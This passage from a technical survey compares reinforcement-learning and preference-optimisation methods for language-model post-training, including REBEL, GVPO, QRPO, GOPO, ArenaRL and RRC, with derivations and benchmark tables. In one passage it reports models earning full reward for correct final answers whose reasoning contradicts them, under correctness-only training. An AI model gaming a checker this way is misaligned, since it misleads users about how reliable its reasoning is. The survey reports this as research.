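| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 89 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109 |
| Starting model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |

P3O's answers were the shortest, so its lead can't come from AI judges' usual tendency to favour long answers. But the PPO checkpoint had moved less from the starting model and earned less reward, so the 57.0% doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL divergence. The experiments also didn't include RLOO, so their results can't separate the benefit of using differences from the benefit of dropping the value network.

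### From policy gradient to regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the KL-penalised objective but change the reference policy as training proceeds. At iteration $t$ they look for a policy that earns more reward without moving far from the current policy, $\pi_t$. The exact solution has the same form as before, with a step size $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

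Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right].$$

We could train the policy by making the two sides agree, were it not for $Z(x)$. Subtracting the same equation for a second response $y'$ removes it. REBEL samples pairs and minimises the squared error that remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right)^2\right].$$

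The trained policy then becomes the new $\pi_t$, generates new pairs, and the process repeats.

Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the policy has produced A and D. Their scores differ by 1.7, so the regression target is an increase of $0.5 \times 1.7 = 0.85$ in the log-odds of A against D. This multiplies the odds by $e^{0.85} \approx 2.34$. If the two responses were equally likely before, the policy now produces A in about 70% of the cases where it produces either one. For A and B, the target is an increase of only 0.05, which multiplies the odds by 1.05.

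At the start of an iteration both log-ratios are zero, and REBEL's first gradient step points in the same direction as P3O's. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes the same connection for larger groups, where one gradient step on a similar squared loss gives REINFORCE with a group baseline. REBEL and P3O differ on later steps. REBEL's push on A and D halves once their log-odds have moved by 0.425, reaches zero at 0.85, and reverses beyond that. P3O's joint clipping would stop both pairs at the same distance, regardless of their reward differences.

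The loss fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities. A could become more likely, D could become less likely, or both could become less likely with D falling faster. If the pairs covered every possible response, the ratios together would determine the whole policy, but in practice training uses only a few responses per prompt.

### Extending the cancellation to groups

*GVPO* (2025) shows that $Z(x)$ also cancels in a group of any size, provided the weights on the responses add up to zero. For each response, its loss compares the score with the policy's log-probability ratio (times $\beta$), after subtracting the group average from each. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, prove that this loss has a single optimum, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, as long as the responses come from a source that could produce everything the reference policy could. The theorem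 applies to the loss averaged over all possible responses, but a group contains only a sample of them.

GVPO is closer to REBEL than it may look. Let $e_i = \beta \log\big(\pi(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big) - r(x,y_i)$ be the error on response $i$, before removing the unknown constant. For a group of $k$ responses,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(e_i - \bar{e}\big)^2 = \frac{1}{2k^2}\sum_{i,\,j}\big(e_i - e_j\big)^2.$$

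With $\beta = 1/\eta$ and the same reference policy, each term on the right is REBEL's loss on one pair. GVPO on A, B, C and D is therefore equivalent to REBEL on all six pairs at once.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE* points out that solving these regressions requires paired responses to be in the same micro-batch (the small portion of data that the hardware processes together), which interferes with common techniques for speeding up training. Other researchers have changed the objective. CoPG (2024) uses a similar loss but keeps the reference policy fixed, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) adapts REBEL to guard against a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use.

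### What the theory guarantees

If the regression had no error on any pair, REBEL would carry out *mirror descent*, a classical optimisation method that improves a solution in steps while limiting the size of each step, measured here by KL divergence. If A, B, C and D start out equally likely and $\eta = 0.5$, two exact iterations reach the optimum for $\beta = 1$ from the earlier example, and twenty reach the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$. Without a further penalty, the policy would keep moving towards the highest-scoring response, so in the TL;DR experiments Gao and colleagues also subtract from each reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

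REBEL is also related to the *natural policy gradient*. An ordinary gradient step limits the change in a model's parameters, whereas a natural gradient step limits the change in its output distribution, which requires a matrix far too large to compute for a language model. Gao and colleagues show that replacing the log-ratios in REBEL's loss with a linear approximation and solving the resulting least-squares problem exactly gives the natural gradient update. They train with AdamW, an ordinary optimiser, so this result is more a motivation for the method than a description of how it updates the model.

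Their main theorem drops the assumption of a perfect fit. Each pair has one response from $\pi_t$ and one from a base distribution $\mu$, which can be an existing dataset or $\pi_t$ itself. Suppose the average squared error on such pairs is at most $\epsilon$ in every iteration. Then after $T$ iterations, at least one of the learned policies earns almost as much reward as any comparison policy $\tilde{\pi}$ we choose. The shortfall is at most

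$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}{T}} + \sqrt{10\,C\,\epsilon}, \qquad C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $A$ bounds the size of the advantages and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. The number $C$ expresses the *coverage condition*, that the training data must include the responses a good policy would give. If the comparison policy always gives an excellent answer that $\mu$ produces once in a thousand attempts, $C$ is at least 1,000. Keeping the second term down to 0.1 would then require an average squared error of one in a million. The bound concerns the reward model's score, so it offers no protection against over-optimisation.

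*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to care about coverage. In its example, the starting model produces the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE drives that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the starting model.

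To see how this happens in the running example, suppose the policy produces A 1% of the time, B 60% and D 39%, and has a separate parameter for each response.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| After one REINFORCE step of size 1 | 0.88% | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| After one exact REBEL iteration, $\eta = 0.5$ | 1.34% | 76.4% | 22.3% |

REINFORCE updates each response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Response B is nearly as good as response A and far more common, so B gains probability at A's expense. REBEL's target multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.05, no matter how rare A is.

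Huang and colleagues prove that a version of REBEL trained on fresh responses avoids this collapse. They also prove that the samples and gradient steps it needs grow only polynomially with how hard it is to find a best response from the starting model. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they don't simply assume that the regression succeeds, but their proof applies to simplified policies that adjust weights on fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features.

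They attribute the benefit to resetting the reference policy at each iteration, which allows a strong KL penalty without tying the policy to its starting point. Versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets have the same kind of guarantees, as do squared-loss methods used to train the Kimi language models, which subtract a baseline from each reward instead of pairing responses. The theory therefore supports local updates more strongly than it supports pairing responses.

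### How REBEL performed

Gao and colleagues trained summarisation policies of three sizes on TL;DR, each with a reward model of the same size. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones for 600 test posts, and averaged the results of their own runs over three seeds.

| Policy | Method | Evaluation win rate | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Starting model | 24.9% | −0.51 | – |
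| | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8 billion | Starting model | 28.2% | −0.38 | – |
| | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |
| 6.9 billion | Starting model | 45.2% | – | – |
| | DPO | 68.4% | – | – |
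| | REINFORCE | 70.7%* | – | – |
| | RLOO, two responses | 74.2%* | – | – |
| | PPO | 77.6%* | – | – |
| | RLOO, four responses | 77.9%* | – | – |
| | REBEL | 78.1% | – | – |

\* Results taken from other papers.

REBEL beat PPO by about three points at the two smaller sizes, with a KL divergence 11% and 7% higher. At the largest size, REBEL, PPO and RLOO with four responses were effectively tied, since REBEL's result varied by 1.7 points between seeds. The REINFORCE and RLOO figures come from *Back to Basics* and the PPO figure from another paper, so small differences there mean little. REBEL had a clearer advantage in time and memory. It used less of both than PPO, which also trains a value network, and than RLOO with four responses, because REBEL generates only two per prompt.

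REBEL was sensitive to its step size, $\eta$. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had an evaluation win rate of 70.2% at $\eta = 1$, but 59.9% at 0.7 and 62.5% at 2, both below iterative DPO. The KL divergence fell from 29.0 to 16.9 when $\eta$ rose from 1 to 2. If the policy were reaching its regression targets, larger steps should have taken it further from the starting model, so the fit at $\eta = 2$ was probably far from the one the theory assumes.

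The comparison between REBEL and iterative DPO is the most direct evidence on whether the size of a score gap is useful. Both methods sample two responses from the current policy, score them with the same reward model and reset the reference policy each iteration. Iterative DPO then uses only which response scored higher, while REBEL uses the difference between the scores. REBEL's evaluation win rate was 7.9 points higher with 1.4 billion parameters and 7.1 points higher with 2.8 billion.

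Some of that advantage may come from how the labels were made. Iterative DPO always labels A the winner over B, although the reward model gives A only a 52.5% chance of winning. Wu and colleagues' online DPO draws its labels at random with those probabilities, so over many labels their frequencies reflect the sizes of the gaps, and the best fit gives the same log-odds as REBEL when $\beta = 1/\eta$. The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that discarding the gap completely hurt performance in their setup. The experiment also changes the loss from logistic to squared, so the gap may not account for the whole difference.

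A second comparison used the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. DPO and the first iteration of REBEL trained on identical pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, which has an AI judge compare answers with GPT-4's, REBEL's win rate was 48.3% after correcting for length, against 44.9% for DPO. Without the correction, the two were nearly level, at 41.8% and 41.6%. More iterations raised REBEL's AlpacaEval results but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 34.5 to 30.0.

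The step size in that first iteration was one million, so fitting a score difference of only 0.01 would require the log-odds to move by 10,000, which no realistic update would achieve. The error therefore hardly changes during training, and REBEL behaves like a policy gradient that weights each pair by its gap, with no effective stopping point. The iteration still tests gaps against binary labels, but it provides little evidence about the value of regression.

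Gao and colleagues also trained an image model to draw 45 kinds of animals, using an aesthetic score learned from human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. REBEL improved faster than a version of PPO without a value network and ended with about the same performance. Unlike the scores from a Bradley–Terry model, these scores were meaningful in absolute terms, but using only the differences between them did not noticeably reduce REBEL's performance.

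### Learning from one response at a time

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, object that a pair can give a misleading signal. Suppose the policy mostly writes answers like D, and the training data contain A and B, which are both better. Reducing a loss on the pair only requires A to become more likely relative to B, which can happen by making B less likely. This is a bigger problem for DPO, which keeps widening the gap between their probabilities, than for REBEL, which targets only a tiny change when the scores are close. Still, no loss on that pair alone trains the policy to make both more likely.

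QRPO instead makes $Z(x)$ computable, so it no longer has to cancel. This term is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. Rare high scores dominate the average, so estimating it directly is impractical. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

QRPO therefore replaces each score with its *quantile*, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. For continuous scores, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. This gives

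$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big),$$

which is the same for every prompt. The policy can now learn from a single response with quantile $q$ by minimising

$$\left(q - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the term $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.77. Training therefore makes a response more likely if it beats more than 77% of the reference policy's responses, and less likely otherwise. A response at the 90th percentile should become about 3.7 times as likely, while one at the median should fall to about 7% of its original probability.

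Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and needs no reference policy. They trained 225 models with each method, so this is a substantial outside test of REBEL's loss. The results below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for each method's best model, chosen on separate validation data.

| Policy and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
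|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

REBEL matched DPO in one case and did worse in the other three. It also did worse on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed and the size of a gap had an obvious meaning. Average pass rates were 26.1% for REBEL, 30.2% for DPO and 32.7% for QRPO. These experiments don't fully replicate REBEL, because they used a fixed reference policy and responses collected in advance, without the repeated resets that Huang and colleagues consider essential. But they cast doubt on the idea that regressing on gaps is generally better than using binary labels.

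One result did favour using the scores. ArmoRM was designed not to reward length for its own sake. Llama policies trained on its scores with REBEL or QRPO showed little length bias, while those trained with DPO or SimPO on labels made from the same scores showed a clear bias towards longer responses. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting scores to labels loses the correction for length.

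Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO as learning from absolute rewards, but a quantile compares a response's score with the scores of the reference policy's responses. It stays the same under any change to a prompt's scores that preserves their order, such as adding a constant to all of them. QRPO's loss needs only one response, but estimating the quantile still requires others to compare it with. In the Magpie-Air experiments, QRPO used only one reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile could only be 0 or 1, depending on which response scored higher. QRPO beat REBEL in those experiments without using the size of the difference between scores.

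## The case for using only the order of responses

QRPO's results suggest that training can work well without using the size of the gap between two scores. Some researchers go further and argue that the size of the gap shouldn't influence the policy at all. Choi and colleagues argue that, because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their scores is more trustworthy than the spacing. They describe reward sizes as noisy, poorly calibrated and likely to go wrong when the policy's responses stop resembling the reward model's training data.

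The Bradley–Terry loss fits the gaps between scores as well as their order, so the case for using only the order depends on the empirical claim that the gaps are unreliable for the responses a policy produces in training. A weakness of this argument is that the order comes from the same scores. When two scores are close, the small gap is the only sign that their order may be wrong, and a ranking discards it.

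### Replacing scores with ranks

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) changes one step of GRPO. It sorts a prompt's $G$ responses by score and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

$$A_i^{\text{GOPO}} = 2 - (\mathrm{rank}_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

The reward model, the clipping and the KL penalty stay the same. For the running example, the two methods give these advantages:

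| Response | Score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.43 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.72 | −2.00 |

C scores above the group average, so GRPO makes it more likely, but it ranks third of four, so GOPO makes it less likely. The difference between A and C grows from 0.29 under GRPO to 2.67 under GOPO, although judges should prefer A to C only 55% of the time.

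Some of this would average out if the order of A, B and C were random each time. Each would then get an average GOPO advantage of 0.67, against −2 for D, which are the same proportions that GRPO gives to three tied responses and one bad one. But a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If it slightly favours longer answers, GOPO turns that preference into a large and consistent push towards them. Choi and colleagues count this amplification as a benefit, arguing that small differences in order can be reliable.

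Ranks protect against a badly wrong score. If the reward model gave A 11.2 instead of 1.2, the GRPO advantages would become 1.72, −0.45, −0.47 and −0.79, so a mistake about A would make training discourage B and C. The GOPO advantages wouldn't change. This protection matters more in large groups, where a single outlier can have a GRPO advantage as large as $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 for four responses and 3.87 for sixteen. GOPO advantages never exceed 2.

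Neither method helps when all the scores are nearly equal, because GRPO and GOPO both magnify trivial gaps. GOPO discards only one thing that GRPO keeps, the relative spacing of scores within a group.

### How GOPO performed

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The tasks included TL;DR summarisation and answering chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset. GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses at the same training step on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the policy that won on most criteria won the comparison.

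GOPO's evaluation win rates against GRPO ranged from 46% to 62%. Each row below covers every reported checkpoint and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is.

| Policy | Task | Average win rate | Range | Results below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Summaries | 55% | 51–62% | 0 of 30 |
| 1.7 billion | Chat | 51% | 47–57% | 8 of 30 |
| 4 billion | Summaries | 53% | 46–60% | 5 of 30 |
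| 4 billion | Chat | 53% | 47–60% | 4 of 30 |
| 8 billion | Summaries | 57% | 52–61% | 0 of 24 |
| 8 billion | Chat | 53% | 46–59% | 5 of 24 |

GOPO has a real but small lead, which is clearest for summaries. With the 4-billion-parameter model, that lead was about 57% over the first three checkpoints and was gone over the last three. It did not fade this way with the 8-billion-parameter model.

GOPO also had a higher average reward-model score throughout training, even though it never used the size of the scores. The IFEval benchmark uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as avoiding commas. On this benchmark, the best GOPO checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training.

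### Faster training or larger steps

The most striking claim for GOPO is that it matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. With the smallest model on summarisation, for example, it did so at step 250 of 500. When GPT-5 compared these half-trained GOPO policies with the final GRPO policies, GOPO won 50% to 53% of the time.

Part of this may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages always have a mean square of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it so. For GOPO the mean square is

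$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i^{\text{GOPO}}\big)^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 12/7, or about 1.71, for eight responses. A typical advantage is therefore $\sqrt{12/7} \approx 1.31$ times as large. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of the gradient grows in the same proportion, and they connect this to the faster rise in KL divergence that they observed with GOPO.

With plain gradient steps, the policy would move further each time. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales gradients and would undo much of that, but the reward would still gain weight relative to the KL penalty, as if $\beta$ were about a quarter smaller. On the simplest account, steps 1.31 times as large would reach the same point in 76% of the steps. The reported reduction was larger, at half the steps, so step size may not be the whole explanation. However, speed was measured only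 roughly, by the point at which one noisy reward curve crosses another's maximum.

The stopping rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers trained the two larger models until GOPO's KL divergence reached the level the smallest model had reached after 500 steps, and compared the methods at matching steps. GRPO moves away from the reference policy more slowly, so its KL divergence was lower when GPT-5 compared the two. It would be fairer to compare the methods at equal KL divergence, as Wu and colleagues did for P3O, or to use a GRPO run with all its advantages multiplied by 1.31.

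### GRPO with two responses

When a group contains only two responses, GRPO uses only their order. Each score differs from the average by half the gap between the scores, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives ±0.71.) A against B therefore counts as much as A against D. GOPO gives ±2, so with two responses it is GRPO with the advantages doubled. P3O and REBEL also train on pairs, but the size of the gap still affects their training because they don't divide by it.

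*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets GRPO as contrastive learning, which trains a model by setting good examples against bad ones, and uses this to connect GRPO to DPO. It proposes training with two responses per prompt, although people usually assume that GRPO needs large groups to estimate its statistics well. It argues that group size affects how noisy the gradient is but not what the gradient estimates.

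The connection is easy to see on the first gradient step. Treating each response as a single action, two-response GRPO follows

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response with the higher score. If the policy still equals the reference policy, DPO's gradient on that pair is the same expression multiplied by $\beta$. The two separate on later steps, because DPO's push weakens as the policy comes to favour the winner, while GRPO's continues until clipping stops it or the policy generates new responses.

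A similar result holds for larger groups if the reward is binary. If a fraction $p$ of the responses succeed, GRPO's unclipped gradient equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the average gradient of the successes and the average gradient of the failures. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that GRPO and DPO both sum the same differences between good and bad responses, but with different positive weights.

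The equivalence fails once a group contains more than two distinct scores. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) shows this with responses scoring 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The first two get advantages of 1 and −1 if they are the whole group, but 1.28 and 0.39 in the group of four. GRPO therefore discourages the second response in the pair but encourages it in the group of four, whereas DPO treats a pair the same way regardless of which other responses the policy produced.

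### Running a tournament

GOPO gets its order from a model that scores responses one at a time. A pairwise judge can supply the order directly, without producing scores whose sizes might be unreliable, but the method must then specify which pairs to compare.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents that plan trips and write research reports. They found that when a judge scores each attempt separately, the scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When they repeatedly rescored the same attempts at one example query, the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between attempts. GRPO then divides by the small spread in scores and trains largely on noise.

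In ArenaRL, the judge instead reads two complete attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and gives each a score. It does this twice with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for whichever comes first, and the attempt with the higher total wins the match. A tournament then turns the matches into a ranking. If the best attempt has rank 0 and the worst $N-1$, the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

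and ordinary group normalisation follows. For four attempts the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These have the same even spacing as GOPO's but the same overall size as GRPO's, so ArenaRL's results can't come from inflated advantages.

The researchers tested five ways to arrange the matches, with eight attempts per prompt. They evaluated the agent on Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel-planning requests on which two language models compare the agent's work with a strong commercial model's. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's win rate was 16.4%.

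| Schedule | Matches for $N$ attempts | Matches for 8 | Win rate on Open-Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each with one anchor | $N-1$ | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (attempts with equal records meet) | about $\frac{N}{2}\log_2 N$ | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | $2N-2$ | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | $2N-2$ | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the matches. The agent first produces an anchor attempt by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge compares every other attempt with this anchor to produce a provisional ranking. The attempts then enter a knockout bracket in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, so that strong attempts don't eliminate each other early. Attempts eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. This method needs fewer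 matches only in groups larger than four, since with four attempts both methods need six.

In its main tests, ArenaRL had a win rate of 41.8% on Open-Travel, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with individually scored answers. On Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 research tasks, the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%. The second comparison is less informative than it looks, because the win rates count only tasks that ended in a valid answer. ArenaRL produced a valid answer on 99% of the tasks and GRPO on only 17%, so GRPO's win rate is based on 17 tasks.

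Another difference between the methods is that ArenaRL's judge read the whole attempt, while GRPO's judge read only the final answer, so some of the gain may come from rewarding good searches and tool calls. On writing tasks, which involve no tools, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points across three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 before reinforcement learning.

### Adding credit for individual steps

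*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, provides a better-controlled comparison. It includes Pref-GRPO, which uses the group win rate as its reward, with a judge that sees only final answers. Pref-GRPO reached 32.2% on Open-Travel, about twice the 16.4% that GRPO reached with the same judge and base model. Comparing answers therefore seems to help a great deal on this benchmark, even when the judge can't see the reasoning.

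ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's seeded tournament and its conversion from ranks to rewards. The judge also identifies the steps that won each match, and training can increase the advantage of those steps by up to a factor of two if the whole attempt ranked in the upper half. The system stores the judge's comments in a memory of useful strategies and adds three of these strategies to the agent's prompt for each new task.

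ArenaFlow scored 55.4% on Open-Travel, against 35.9% for ArenaRL. Both started reinforcement learning without the supervised training that preceded ArenaRL's earlier result of 41.8%. ArenaFlow scored 41.2% without its strategy memory, so the memory accounted for most of the improvement. Removing credit for individual steps lowered the score to 48.6%.

Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluation judges, so the agent might have learned to match that model's particular preferences. Another run suggests this isn't the main explanation, because ArenaFlow scored 56.8% with GPT-5 as the training judge, even though neither evaluation judge was a GPT model.

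The researchers also counted the judge calls for eight prompts with 16 attempts each. GRPO needed 128, ArenaRL 240, ArenaFlow 248 and Pref-GRPO 960. These figures count each match once, so judging every match in both orders would double a tournament's total. They also understate the computation needed to read whole attempts, since ArenaRL made fewer than twice as many calls as GRPO but used about five times as many tokens.

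### Counting wins

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with generative reward models. A common way to get a number from such a model is to ask it whether response A or B is better and use the probability it assigns to the answer "A". But once the model has written out its reasoning, that reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related test with a model that judged single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

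Their method, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), counts wins at 0.1 points each and ignores the probabilities. One version compares every pair in the group, which takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls for $m$ responses. The other compares each response with $n$ fixed anchors written by the reference policy, which takes $mn$ calls. Wang and colleagues present the anchor version as needing less computation, but with eight responses it takes fewer calls only if there are three anchors or fewer. Their main experiments used eight anchors, which takes 64 calls per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 28.

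They also say that win counts make reward gaps reflect differences in quality, but this is doubtful when responses are compared only within a group. If a consistent judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, they always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close A, B and C are. Anchors preserve more information, because A, B and C might each beat six of the eight anchors while D beats one. The anchor win count is close to QRPO's quantile, since it estimates what share of the reference policy's responses a new one would beat.

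An inconsistent judge can produce more informative win counts. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. The wins are then 2, 2, 2 and 0, which group normalisation turns into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, very near the GRPO advantages from the original scores. RRC can also remove such cycles by searching for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, which restores the counts to 3, 2, 1 and 0. Removing them improved AlpacaEval 2 results slightly, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

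The table shows results for a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and reward models of the same size. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.4% on Arena-Hard v2.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one response | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
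| Wins within the group, eight votes per pair | 40.0% | 10.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

The scalar model was trained on the same preference pairs as the generative model but not on the annotators' written explanations, so the first row differs from the others in more than the form of the reward. The second row is a closer match for the win counts because it also relies on comparisons, with the policy's most likely response as the only opponent. Counting wins against several opponents beat it by at least about three points on AlpacaEval 2.

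Extra computation doesn't seem to explain that lead. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. The probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. RRC reached 36.4% using wins within the group and 35.8% using wins against anchors. The anchor version trained faster than the within-group version despite needing more than twice as many calls. Generating the anchors in advance saves some work during training but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

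### Ranking the correct answers in one call

A judge can also read the whole group at once. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses this approach for questions about images, where a program can check the final answer but not the reasoning. In one example, a model derives $X = -11$, writes 10 as its answer and still receives the full reward because 10 is correct. When they trained a model only on correct answers, its accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer.

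Their judge reads all the correct responses to a prompt together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. If $K$ responses are correct, a response that ranks above $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}.$$

Subtracting the average of these scores gives a number between −0.5 and 0.5, which the researchers add to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Correct responses therefore receive between 0.5 and 1.5, and incorrect ones always receive 0.

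The judge can avoid GOPO's treatment of C by declaring ties. If A, B and C were all correct and equally well reasoned, and D were correct but badly reasoned, the adjustments would be 0.17 for each of the first three and −0.5 for D. The method needs one call per prompt, whereas scoring responses individually needs one call per response. However, that call must include every correct response, so it gets longer as the group grows.

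Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with eight responses per prompt and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. They counted an answer as reliable if it was correct and its reasoning supported it.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Reliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Correctness plus a score for each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
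| Correctness plus a judge's score for each response | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Correctness plus a ranking of the correct responses | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The last two rows use the same judge, gpt-oss-20b, so they come close to isolating the effect of comparing responses instead of scoring them. Comparing responses raised the share of reliable answers by 2.4 percentage points. Each percentage has a standard error of about one point from the choice of questions alone, so the result favours ranking but is not conclusive. Most of the improvement over training on correctness alone came from having a judge assess the reasoning, whether by scoring or by comparing.

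The researchers also tried three other ways to turn the same rankings into rewards, including one in which the reward fell exponentially from the top rank. The share of reliable answers stayed between 53.2% and 54.7%. On this task, the exact spacing of rewards mattered little once the judge had ranked the responses. This weakens the case for GOPO's even spacing as much as the case for preserving the original gaps.

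### Pairwise judges in model reports

Some developers now use pairwise judges in full training runs, as the reports on Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Beam show. Comparing every pair, as Nemotron-Cascade 2 does, takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses, four times as many as a seeded tournament.

Beam's anchor comparisons take less computation but give coarser rewards. If the anchor in the running example were better than D but worse than the rest, the plain verdicts would be three wins and a loss, and group normalisation would again give 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If all four responses beat the anchor, or all four lost to it, their rewards would be identical and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. An anchor verdict is a binary reward, so whenever the verdicts differ, the unclipped GRPO update contrasts winners with losers, much as DPO does with pairs that people have already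 labelled.

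## The case for training directly on preferred and rejected responses

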